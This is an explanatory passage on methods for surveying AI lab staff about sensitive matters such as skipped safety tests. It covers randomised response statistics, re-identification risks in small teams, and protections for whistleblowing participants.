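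Randomised response lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own true answer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the basic idea in 1965. In one version, a survey asks, "Have you seen your employer skip a promised safety test?" Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly.

If s is the true share of people who have seen a skipped test, the expected share who say "yes" is:

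L = 0.5 + 0.5s

Rearranging gives:

s = 2L − 1

If 60 out of 100 people say "yes", L is 0.6 and the estimated share who have seen a skipped test is 20%. A manager who saw one person's "yes" couldn't tell whether it came from the coin. If the true share is 20%, only a third of the people who say "yes" have seen a skipped test.

The coin makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 people, its standard error, a measure of how much chance could move the result, is:

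2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.098, or about 10 percentage points

If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would be:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

A rough 95% range would run from almost zero to 39% with the coin, compared with 12% to 28% without it. To match the precision of the direct question, the survey would need about 600 people, which is more than the entire safety staff of some labs. Randomised response is therefore worth using only if fear would make many people lie when asked directly.

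The coin-flip method also depends on people following the instructions. Someone who has seen nothing wrong may refuse to say "yes" just because a coin came up heads. If one person in ten always says "no", the expected share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to 54%, and the estimated share of people who have seen something wrong falls from 20% to 8%.

The coin protects people less well in small teams. Suppose a manager knows that exactly one of five employees spoke to a reporter, and gets hold of their answers to a question about press contact. The person who spoke must have said "yes", so anyone who said "no" is cleared. On average, two of the other four employees would be cleared. If all four were, the manager would know who had talked. Researchers should therefore avoid storing answers by team, even when each answer is randomized.

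A coin toss also cannot recover the views of people who never open the survey. If only 100 of 1,000 employees take part, 90% of the answers are missing.

### Asking people to risk their jobs

A lab employee may risk little by talking to a researcher about the future of AI, but describing a particular failed test could end their career. The employee takes most of that risk, while the researcher gets a publication and the public gets the information. Whistleblower laws rarely protect disclosures to researchers, so an employee may not be legally safe even if a university's ethics board has approved the study.

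Staff who take part in interviews or surveys could face serious harm. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing damaged careers in 43% to 57% of its cases, and that four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Of six named whistleblowers whom AIWI followed, only one still worked for the company where they had raised concerns. Most survey respondents don't report wrongdoing, but an interview participant can reveal a secret while answering an innocent question.

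Academics should be careful not to promise more secrecy than they can provide. Interviewers for an oral history project at Boston College assured former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their recordings would stay secret until they died. US courts later ordered the college to give some of the recordings to the police. A company that sued a former employee might also try to obtain a researcher's notes. It is safest to collect only the secrets the study needs, and to destroy the list linking names to transcripts as soon as possible.

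Removing a name from a quotation may not stop colleagues from identifying the speaker. For example, a report might quote a research scientist at a large lab who studies how models reason and used to be a physicist. The lab may have hundreds of research scientists, but only 20 who study that subject, and only one of those 20 may be a former physicist. Colleagues may also recognize a favourite phrase or an argument that the speaker often makes.

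Details about recruitment can narrow the search further. Field and colleagues name some of the workshops where they found participants, and the papers accepted at such workshops are usually public. They sensibly don't say how they recruited each participant. But an appendix names one student's university, although the researchers promised only a general description in the consent script. The student may have approved this, and the quotations were about technical milestones. The same detail could be much more dangerous beside a complaint about an employer.

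Statistics can identify people too. If a report shows that three members of a 12-person team distrust their lab's leaders, and that two of the 11 non-managers do, anyone can subtract and learn that the manager does as well. Researchers should therefore combine results from small teams before publishing them, even though this may hide a problem that affects only one team.

Requiring written permission from employers would protect participants from discipline, but it would also let the communications team exclude critics. It seems better to warn people that their contract or media policy may apply, suggest that they contact the researcher from a personal account, and let them decide whether to take part. They may need longer than 48 hours to change their minds, especially if they want to talk to a lawyer first.
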